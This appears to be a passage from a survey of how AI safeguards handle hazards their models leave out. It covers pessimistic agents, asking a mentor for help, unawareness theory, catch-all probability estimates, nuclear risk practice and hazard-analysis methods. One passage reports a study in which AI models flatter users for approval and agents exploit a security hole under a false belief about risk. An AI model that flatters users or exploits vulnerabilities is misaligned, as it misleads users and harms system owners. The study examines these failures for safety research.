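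At each step, the agent collects hypotheses in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those hypotheses. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it includes less likely hypotheses. The agent can also hand the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It defers when it estimates that the mentor's reward would exceed its own worst-case reward by a random margin, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

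Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize, within certain limits on time and memory, from the agent's history and its next action. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either E never happens, or the mentor chooses the action that first brings it about. Here μ is the true world, w(μ) is its prior, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

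Suppose E is "the robot loads a shelf with rusty brackets". The robot's camera can detect rust, but nobody has told the robot that rust matters. Its hypothesis class includes a world μ_E identical to the real one until the robot loads a rusty shelf, after which all rewards are zero. Until E happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its starting value, c_E. If β is high enough to bring μ_E into the set, loading the rusty shelf has a worst-case value of zero. The robot then prefers another action or asks the mentor.

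This goes much further than recording a gap, because the designers never have to think of the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor for help falls towards zero.

But how high β must be depends on the event. If w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.01, then β = 0.99 gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.01/0.001, or −9, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995. Designers cannot calculate c_E for an event they have not thought of. No single β gives a useful guarantee for every event, because infinitely many worlds like μ_E must share a total prior of 1, so some have very little. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the weight of the true world before the agent takes over, but that leaves c_E unchanged.

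The argument about two worlds with the same record also applies here. The theorem only covers events that can be recognized from the agent's history and its next action. If a weak shelf looks exactly like the sound ones the robot has loaded many times, "loads a weak shelf" is not such an event. A full history of camera images distinguishes far more situations than a three-item checklist, so this limit is less severe than it was for the warehouse robot.

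Precedent is also an imperfect guide to safety. Loading a blue crate can be as unprecedented as loading a rusty shelf, and the agent may ask the mentor about both. Once the mentor has loaded a rusty shelf without trouble, the theorem's protection no longer covers the agent doing the same, so that protection is only as good as the mentor's judgment.

The theorem also assumes that the true world is in the class. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption innocuous when the class includes every computable world, which is reasonable if the true world is computable. But with that class, the agent cannot calculate its posteriors in practice. Their approximate algorithm has to evaluate every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for 90% of the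 previous step's) and a precision of 1%, the horizon is 44 steps and there are about 5 × 10³⁹ sequences. They acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when the class is very simple, but a very simple class is also the most likely to leave out the true world.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

A system whose hypothesis class omits the truth can still become very confident as it learns from data. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, its posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a hypothesis's predicted probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over what actually happens. The closest hypothesis may predict ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about a rare collapse.

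The problem can sustain itself when the system's own actions determine which data it sees. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe this situation. In such an equilibrium, the system takes the action that looks best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that, among the hypotheses it considers, best fit the data that action produces. The beliefs can be false, but the system never sees the data that would overturn them.

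*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI models that flatter their users. The AI model can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and its goal is the user's approval. Every hypothesis it considers wrongly assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose the true rates are 60% for agreeing and 80% for correcting. An AI model that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that starts by correcting sees 80% approval, infers that agreeing would win approval only 20% of the time, and keeps correcting. Both behaviours are equilibria, and in each case the data fit the model's beliefs perfectly.

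When both rates are below 50%, neither behaviour is stable. The AI model gets poor results from agreement, infers that correction must work well, tries it, gets poor results again and switches back.

A class of hypotheses can also allow too narrow a range of risks. In a second model, an agent can exploit a security hole or report it. Exploiting the hole gains 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent is caught, while reporting it gains a certain 10. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 80%, but the class allows no value above 10%. However often the agent is caught, it settles on 10%, the nearest value available. It expects to gain 80 points per attempt but loses 60 on average. A safeguard whose hypotheses all treated collapses as rare would underestimate the risk of falling shelves in the same way.

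Xu and colleagues tested both models on AI systems from six model families, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without retraining them. At each of 50 steps, the prompt showed the results of the previous ten steps. In the flattery experiment, the systems reliably corrected users when approval for correction was above 50% and approval for agreement was below 50%, as the theory predicts. Outcomes varied widely when both rates were high, and the systems switched often when both were low.

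This pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that the systems held the assumed false belief. A habit of repeating whatever was rewarded and switching after a failure would produce similar results. Xu and colleagues assumed the belief came from training and did not measure it separately.

The security experiment is weaker evidence because the agents' beliefs came from their instructions. Xu and colleagues told one group of agents that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These agents exploited the hole almost every time, even when they were certain to be caught. Agents told that the risk was above 90% almost never did so, even when the actual risk was zero. The experiment therefore shows that AI models can follow an instruction to hold a belief against the evidence, but not that training produces such beliefs.

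Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should make dangerously optimistic hypotheses impossible to represent. This could help with a known hazard such as the security hole, since an agent that cannot believe the risk is low will not take it. It helps little with an unmodeled hazard, because designers must first know which risk the agent should be pessimistic about.

### What the reward leaves out

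Omissions also affect an agent's goal. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on counters that held only mugs and ingredients. Later it finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed an early remedy in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If none of those environments contained lava, the written reward provides almost no evidence about lava, so the agent remains unsure whether crossing it is good or bad. The average reward for crossing may be zero across these possibilities, and an agent that maximizes the average would cross. The agent avoids the lava only if it also plans to avoid risk. In effect, the method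 records the designer's omission as uncertainty, provided that the agent's features distinguish lava from other ground.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) used a mathematical model to study an agent whose reward includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Because the attributes compete for limited resources, the agent raises the rewarded ones by drawing on the rest. They identified conditions under which continued optimization makes people's overall welfare arbitrarily low. For instance, if a warehouse robot is rewarded only for the number of crates it stores, time spent inspecting shelves reduces its reward, so stronger optimization leads it to inspect less. They also found that people can do better by updating the reward as the agent works, which requires noticing what is going wrong.

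The reward can shape what a learned model of the world contains. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that predicts only what it needs for planning, without reconstructing its observations. Two histories can lead to the same reward predictions but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. A model trained this way may discard that variable, even though the sensors recorded it.

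### Asking for help before an irreversible error

Trial and error can reveal an omitted hazard only after the agent has met it, and exploration under unawareness has the same problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that most learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour and see what works, which is acceptable only if no mistake is catastrophic. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a choice between two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. Without further information, an agent cannot tell which is which until it is too late.

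The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and can ask a mentor what to do. Before following its usual learning algorithm, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. If that situation is too different, the agent asks. It does not need a hypothesis about what might go wrong, so an unfamiliar shelf can prompt a question even if the agent has no concept of a load limit. This is an exception to the rule that hazards without an entry give no warning.

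The method needs an assumption called local generalization instead of a true hypothesis. If situations s and s′ are a distance d apart, then using in s the action that the mentor chose in s′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.01, reusing the mentor's action adds at most two percentage points of risk. Under this and some standard assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Over time, the agent therefore performs nearly as well as the mentor on average and asks questions less and less often.

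The assumption of local generalization must now provide much of what the hypothesis class provided before. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a description that records only size places two very different cases close together, and local generalization fails. They reply that a better description would place the two cases far apart. For the shelf, the distance must reflect whatever makes a shelf weak. If a weak shelf and a sound one have the same description, the distance between them is zero and the agent does not ask for help. Earlier work by Plaut and co-authors proved that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a mentor.

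The number of questions can also be large. The bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in the description. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps give about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000, more than half of all steps, with ten. A description with more dimensions can separate more hazards, but it weakens the guarantee that the agent will soon manage without help.

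Plaut calls the requirement for perfectly calculated distances unrealistic, and experiments support this. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with a coin at the right end of every level learned to run to the right. When Plaut and co-authors moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at each step, so the agent was more likely to get help the longer a level went unsolved. This worked because running to the wall did no harm in the game. The method would not prevent an error that is immediately catastrophic.

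If no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), study an agent that chooses between its trained policy and doing nothing. It explores cautiously outward from familiar inputs, assuming that rewards change gradually as inputs become less familiar. They prove that when every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

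## Reserving a place for what has not been thought of

A designer who worries about missing entries can add the entry "there may be hazards not listed here". This catch-all category stands for everything the rest of the model leaves out. On the warehouse robot's checklist, it would be a fourth line, below the gripper, the path and the empty shelf.

That line would always read "unknown", because no measurement can show that nothing is missing. If the rule for placing crates requires it to read "none", the robot never puts a crate down. If the rule ignores the line, the robot behaves as it did before. If the robot asks a person about every unknown, it asks about every crate. The line is useful only if it gives a degree, such as a probability, that the designer can weigh against the benefit of acting. The first question is whether a model can represent its own unawareness at all, which economists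 and logicians have studied since the 1980s.

### The unawareness theorem

*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes unawareness from two milder conditions, risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can list the relevant possibilities and give them probabilities. Under ambiguity, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to settle. Under unawareness, some of the possibilities have never come to mind.

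The standard model of knowledge starts with a set S of states, each a full description of how things might be. An event is a set of states, so "the shelf is weak" is the set of all states in which the shelf is weak. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E is the case, and U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, considered four conditions:

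- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of an event does not know that it is the case, and does not know that it does not know.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event.
- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: an agent knows whatever is true in every state.

Each sounds reasonable. Someone who can say "I am unaware that the shelf might be weak" has already thought of weak shelves, which is the idea behind KU introspection. But if all four hold, the agent is never unaware of anything. Schipper gives the proof in one line, where ¬ means "not" and ∅ is the empty set:

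U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Let E be "the shelf is weak" and U be "the robot is unaware of E", and suppose U is true. By AU introspection, the robot is also unaware of U. Plausibility then implies that the robot does not know that it does not know U. But by KU introspection, "the robot does not know U" is true in every state, so necessitation implies that the robot does know that it does not know U, which is a contradiction.

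Dekel and colleagues show that giving up necessitation is not enough. If an agent who knows one thing also knows whatever follows from it, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Necessitation could be replaced with the weaker requirement that an agent who is aware of a statement knows simple tautologies about it, such as "the shelf is weak or it is not", but then an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

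The example is a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. A human intruder would make the dog bark, and an intruding dog would make the cat howl. The night is silent, but Watson does not think about what that means, so he still considers it possible that a human, a dog or nobody came. He seems unaware of a human intruder. In the model, though, "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as "nobody came". Watson can never tell that nobody came, and he knows he cannot tell, so under the model's definition he is aware of that event and therefore of his own unawareness.

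### Replies to the theorem

The theorem's conditions concern specific events, so it is less of a problem for a catch-all category than its title suggests. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, and object only to the idea that he knows which event it is.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) presents a small model in which an agent has this kind of knowledge. The agent cannot tell which of four states it is in. In each state it is unaware of some event, so it knows that it is unaware of something. But for any event it is unaware of in the actual state, there is another state it cannot rule out in which it is aware of that event. So there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of. The catch-all entry on the robot's checklist has the same form, since it refers to hazards in general without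 naming one.

Fritz and Lederman also argue that the theorem does not rule out unawareness of specific events. The proof applies the conditions in every state of the model, but some states only describe what the agent considers possible. For example, an analyst studying rational people who doubt each other's rationality needs states in which people are irrational, without predicting that anyone will be. Fritz and Lederman use a three-state example to prove that the contradiction disappears if the conditions on unawareness hold only in the states that the model is meant to describe.

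In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) instead rejects the part of Plausibility that implies that an agent who knows that it does not know E must be aware of E. This implication seems right for sentences, because nobody can think "I do not know that the shelf is weak" without thinking of weak shelves, but the model's events are sets of states. In the proof, "the robot does not know about its unawareness" is the set of all states, which is the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining". The robot can know that trivial event without thinking of shelves. Holliday compares this to a student who is aware of a number but not of another number from which it could be calculated. If Plausibility makes an exception for such trivial events, an agent can meet the other conditions and still be unaware of something.

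A third group of replies gives the agent a smaller set of states than the analyst has. Schipper illustrates these models with the owner of a firm worth $100 a share and a possible buyer. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would cut the value by $20, and the buyer has thought of an innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, but each knows what the other has missed. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) keeps the single set of states and redefines knowledge.

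These replies make a strong case that a model can consistently include "something is missing". The theorem also barely applies to a simple checklist, which contains only its entries, without the logical consequences that necessitation requires. None of the replies lets an agent name the specific event it is unaware of, although Schipper's example suggests that someone with a different model might name it.

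### How people fill in "all other problems"

People tend to underestimate the probability of a catch-all category. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978 and again in 2012 as *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into types of cause and then into more specific causes. The experiments used one about why a car fails to start.

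The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused, as described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Some saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

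Anyone who noticed the omissions should have moved the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems". Most of it went to the branches that were still there:

| Group and missing branches | "All other" on the full tree | Correct "all other" on the shortened tree | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; no battery, fuel system or engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
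| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where students with the full tree attributed 26% of delays to the battery alone. Students whose tree had no battery branch attributed only 23% to all unlisted causes combined, although drivers know that batteries go flat.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. In the table, however, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students on the same shortened tree. Expertise may have helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the short one.

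A second study repeated the result and found that people given a shortened tree also thought failures to start were less likely overall. This error is worse for a safeguard than misplacing probability within the tree, because an incomplete list makes the whole activity look safer.

Doctors make similar errors. In a 1995 study, Donald Redelmeier, Derek Koehler and co-workers described a young woman's abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Some doctors saw two possible diagnoses and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The others saw the same two diagnoses and three more, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although both figures cover the same illnesses.

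Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: people may not think of unlisted causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. That trust would make their answers more reasonable than they look, since a competent engineer's list probably does contain the main causes. But the same trust is dangerous in a safeguard if its list is short because nobody looked further.

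All these experiments concern causes that the participants could have named if asked, so they measure how badly people allow for things they know but do not have in mind. Nobody can run the same test on hazards that no one has thought of, because there is no full tree to compare with. People are probably no better at allowing for those hazards.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results, called support theory, in 1994. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

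s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)).

The central assumption is that breaking a description into named parts can increase its total support but not reduce it. If A covers the separate cases A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the parts may remind people of forgotten cases or make those cases more vivid.

In one of their studies, people put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Other participants gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The fault-tree results follow the same pattern, and Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made that branch seem more important.

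For example, suppose the hazards on a checklist have a combined support of 9 and "other hazards" has a support of 1. The catch-all gets 10%. If someone names a few of those other hazards and their combined support rises to 3, their share rises to 25%, even though nothing about the warehouse has changed.

Having people name as many hazards as they can before they estimate the remainder probably helps, but it can go too far. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable regardless of the evidence, citing early debates about recombinant DNA in which hypothetical dangers came to be treated as real. Support theory explains why the estimate depends on the wording, but not which wording gives the right estimate.

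### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

Records of past incidents can give an estimate that depends less on wording. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at N₁/n, where n is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked it out while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

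To see why, we can treat each past incident in turn as if it were the latest. It would have been a surprise only if no other incident on record was of the same kind, which is true of exactly N₁ of the n incidents.

The algebra makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind i. Kind i appears exactly once in n incidents with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of N₁/n is

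Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The factor (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that kind i has not appeared in n − 1 incidents. The sum is therefore the expected chance that the nth incident will be of a new kind. The chance for incident n + 1 is lower by at most 1/n, so the estimate is slightly too high, which is the cautious direction.

Suppose the warehouse has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 kinds of incident have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. If one placement in 500 leads to an incident, the chance of a new kind of incident is about 0.012% per placement, or one in 8,300. This gives the catch-all entry a value without anyone having to imagine a specific hazard, such as a weak shelf.

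The calculation assumes that incidents are independent draws from a stable source. If the warehouse switches to heavier crates, the old record may be a poor guide to the new hazards. The calculation also assumes that staff recognize a new kind of incident when it happens. If they record a collapsed shelf as "dropped crate", they count a new hazard as an old one. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort incidents, because treating falls from the left and right sides of a shelf as different kinds could raise N₁ without any new danger.

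The method is weakest for rare disasters. It estimates how often new kinds of incidents will occur, regardless of how much harm they do. A hazard that causes one incident in 100,000 adds only 0.001 percentage points to the total, even if it would destroy the building. Like any method that learns by trial and error, it also counts a hazard only after an incident.

### Bounds from trials without failure

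A record with no serious failures at all can still support an upper limit. If the probability of failure is p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 placements without serious harm, the upper limit is about 0.3%. This limit covers every cause of failure, including those that nobody has named, because it is calculated from outcomes alone. It is therefore one of the better replies to the claim that safeguards cannot account for unmodeled hazards.

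The amount of such evidence needed rises quickly with the stakes. For the lunar handover with a benefit of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is about 2%, and around 150 deliveries without a loss would bring the upper limit down to it. With a loss of 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01%, and it would take around 30,000 deliveries without a loss.

The trials must also resemble future use, and someone must be able to recognize a failure. If Huang and colleagues' 21,000 trials without a hazardous action had all been alike, they would give an upper limit of about 0.014% on the rate of such actions. That limit would apply only to false preconditions on the executor's own list.

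### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to count, so engineers calculate their probability from the probabilities of component failures, and the result covers only the sequences of failures that someone has included. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, first published in 2009 as NUREG-1855, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about what is missing, and treats it separately from uncertainty about the model's numbers and assumptions.

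Some omissions are known, such as when an analysis leaves out earthquakes to save work. Analysts can then add the missing part, show that even a pessimistic estimate of it is small, or restrict the decisions that rely on the analysis. For unknown omissions, the guidance does not require a probability. Regulators instead rely on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring of the plant in operation.

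A calculated risk is not enough, as a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows. Slovic and colleagues report that the fire damaged all five of the plant's emergency core cooling systems because the cables that controlled them ran close together. Suppose an analyst gives each of five such systems a 1% chance of failing and treats them as independent. The calculated chance that all five fail is one in 10 billion. But if the chance of a fire that disables all five is one in 100,000, the true risk is about 100,000 times the calculated one. In general, the lower the calculated risk, the more likely it is that most of the real risk comes from what the analysis left out.

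The first large study of this type, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, gave uncertainty ranges for its results. In 1978, official reviewers were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. They cited inadequate data and poor statistics among their reasons, so missing accident sequences were only part of the problem. Experts' ranges are often too narrow even for a single well-defined quantity. Seven internationally known engineers once predicted the height at which an embankment would cause its clay foundation to fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it.

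### Whether a catch-all can carry a precise value

The nuclear practice of not assigning a probability to unknown omissions has some philosophical support. A Bayesian update depends on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, but a catch-all hypothesis such as "something not on the list" makes no definite prediction. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that this probability cannot be determined for a catch-all hypothesis, and recommended comparing only the named hypotheses.

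The same difficulty arises with the shelf. Suppose a designer gives "some unlisted hazard" a prior probability of 2%, and the shelf then holds ten crates. If such a hazard would give each crate a 10% chance of bringing down the shelf, the ten successes reduce the probability to about 0.7%. If the hazard builds up slowly, like the water leak, the probability stays at 2%. The designer cannot choose between these figures without imagining particular hazards, and those that come to mind may not be typical of those that do not.

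However, the designer still has to decide whether to allow the handover. A designer who allows it with a loss of 50 is acting as if the chance of loss were below 2%, whether or not anyone writes that number down. Writing it down at least lets other people criticize it. Sometimes a record of similar projects also provides a reasonable estimate without any list of causes. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, but that engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure for new dams.

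A range of probabilities is a reasonable compromise. If the designer can defend only "between 0.1% and 1%", the handover is worth between 0.49 and 0.95 units, so it should go ahead anywhere in that range. If the range is 0.5% to 10%, the value lies between −4.1 and 0.75, and the range does not settle whether to go ahead. The designer then needs more evidence or a rule, such as blocking the action whenever the lowest value is negative. Someone must still defend the ends of the range, so the dispute remains, but using a range shows when a precise number would change the decision. A precise estimate seems justified where a stable record exists. For a new system in a new environment, any single figure would mostly reflect the preferences of whoever chose it and can easily give false assurance.

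### What the entry can change

Attaching a probability or a range to the catch-all category can make a safeguard more cautious in general. Suppose the chance of an unlisted hazard is 0.1% per placement and the loss is 50 units. The robot should then decline any placement worth less than about 0.05 units. This rule stops the least valuable placements, which may not be the most dangerous ones. The robot still puts a valuable crate on the weak shelf, because the catch-all category adds the same estimated risk to every shelf.

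The entry can also justify wider margins. Halving the permitted load on every shelf protects against rust, leaks and bad brackets, as long as these problems take away less than half of a shelf's strength. The entry can also guide the search for missing constraints. At a Good–Turing estimate of 6%, the next 50 incident reports should reveal up to three new kinds of problem, so they are worth reading. At 0.5%, it would take about 200 reports to find one, and the effort might be more useful elsewhere.

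Separate records can make the entry more specific. If the warehouse keeps separate tallies for its old and new buildings, it may find that the new one produces far more surprises, and the robot can be more cautious there. But within each building, the robot still cannot use the entry to tell a weak shelf from a sound one with the same record. The failure rate for new dams has the same limitation. A rate of one in 300 is a good reason to take care whenever engineers fill a new reservoir, but the rate was the same for Idaho's Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976, as for the dams that held.

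## Searching for missing constraints before deployment

A warehouse engineer who asks what could make a shelf fail may think of its load limit before the robot places any crates. In hazard analysis, a team asks such questions systematically, going through a description of the system with a fixed set of prompts and writing down what could go wrong. Each answer can become a new constraint in the safeguard's model. The safeguard can then mark that constraint as unknown and check it.

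### Three methods applied to one agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent free up space in a shared file store. Every evening, a tool gives the agent a list of files that nobody has opened for a year. The agent chooses which ones to remove and calls a delete tool. Before each deletion, a gate checks that the agent has permission and that the file's listed last-opened date is more than a year old. A backup program copies the store every night.

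A team doing failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts by listing the ways each component could fail, with causes and effects. The team usually scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

According to *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, analysts conducting a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) divide a process into points and use guide words to think of departures from what should happen at each one. The guide words include "more", "late" and "other than".

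Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it because many accidents in complex systems happen when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, diagram who or what controls each process, look for ways each control action could be unsafe, and work out what could cause those unsafe actions. A control action can be unsafe because the controller withholds it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

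Applied to the file agent, the three methods might produce these entries:

| Method | Prompt | Possible harm | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The listing tool fails | An update corrupts the dates, so files in daily use look old | The dates agree with a second record |
| FMEA | The backup program fails | Copying stopped weeks ago, so deletions are permanent | A recent backup exists and works |
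| HAZOP | "More" | The agent names a folder and deletes everything in it | The number of files stays below a nightly limit |
| HAZOP | "Late" | Someone opens a file between the listing and the deletion | The date is still old enough at the moment of deletion |
| HAZOP | "Other than" | The item is a link, and the tool deletes files in another store | The path ends inside this store |
| STPA | The agent withholds a deletion | The store fills up and staff cannot save their work | Free space stays above a minimum |
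| STPA | The agent deletes in the wrong circumstances | The company needs the file for a court case | No order to keep the file is in force |
| STPA | The agent stops too soon | Half a dataset remains, and a later user takes it for the whole | Linked files go together or not at all |

The last step of STPA can also reveal a conflict between two programs. Suppose the backup program discards its copy of a deleted file after 30 days, and an accountant opens a certain tax file once every 13 months. Both programs do what their designers intended, but the file may be permanently gone when the accountant next needs it. An FMEA team might also notice this conflict, but FMEA prompts direct attention to broken components.

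Suppose a supplier's computer reads a price list from the store through a connection that nobody documented. Reading the file this way does not update its last-opened date. When the agent deletes the list, the supplier's program treats every price as zero. The company's description of the system does not mention the supplier, so an FMEA has no component to examine, a HAZOP no step and an STPA no controller. An analyst may still ask who else reads the files, since people know more than the diagram contains, but no prompt in the table requires that question.

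*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring this search. In its version of STPA for software agents, developers first list the people the agent could affect, including those who never use it, then note what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. In one example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the reason in its email to colleagues. Each tool works correctly, but using them together causes harm.

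From this loss, Doshi and colleagues derive the rule that an email must leave out details that should be kept from its recipient. They then used Alloy, a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a set length, and it found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is strong evidence about the modeled tools and rules, but people still have to identify everyone affected. Doshi and colleagues focus on agents with one narrow task because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

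### Comparing teams and methods

If these methods found nearly every hazard, two competent teams would produce similar lists for the same system. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested this at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. They formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other spent two hours on SWIFT, a method built around "what if" questions. Both had the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

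The FMEA group found 72 risks, 42 of which had no match on the SWIFT group's list. The SWIFT group found 61, 33 of which had no match on the FMEA group's list. The groups also differed on serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyze further. The SWIFT group had a partial match for five of them and nothing similar for the other seven.

Different people used the two methods, and for different lengths of time, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the methods. But teams that use the same method also disagree. Two teams from an English hospital trust did separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists.

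*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Three groups, totaling 21 students, applied the methods in rotation to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. On average, STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took the longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Per minute, STPA produced only about 10% more requirements than FMEA.

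Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these percentages recall, which normally means the share of all real cases that a method finds. Here each percentage is a method's share of the total that the three methods produced, and the percentages add up to 100. They therefore don't measure how many hazards all three methods missed.

Raw counts are even harder to interpret. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 analyses of radiotherapy systems. FMEAs of the ordinary patient journey listed from 11 to 216 failures, partly because the teams described the process in different detail. One study that applied both FMEA and STPA to the same kind of treatment found 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios with STPA. These are different units, so the larger number does not show that STPA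 found more hazards.

STPA seems better suited to software and to interactions between working parts, but *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarizes comparisons on ships, robots and car brakes in which several researchers recommend combining it with another method. The low overlap between teams also supports using more than one method and more than one team when the stakes justify the cost.

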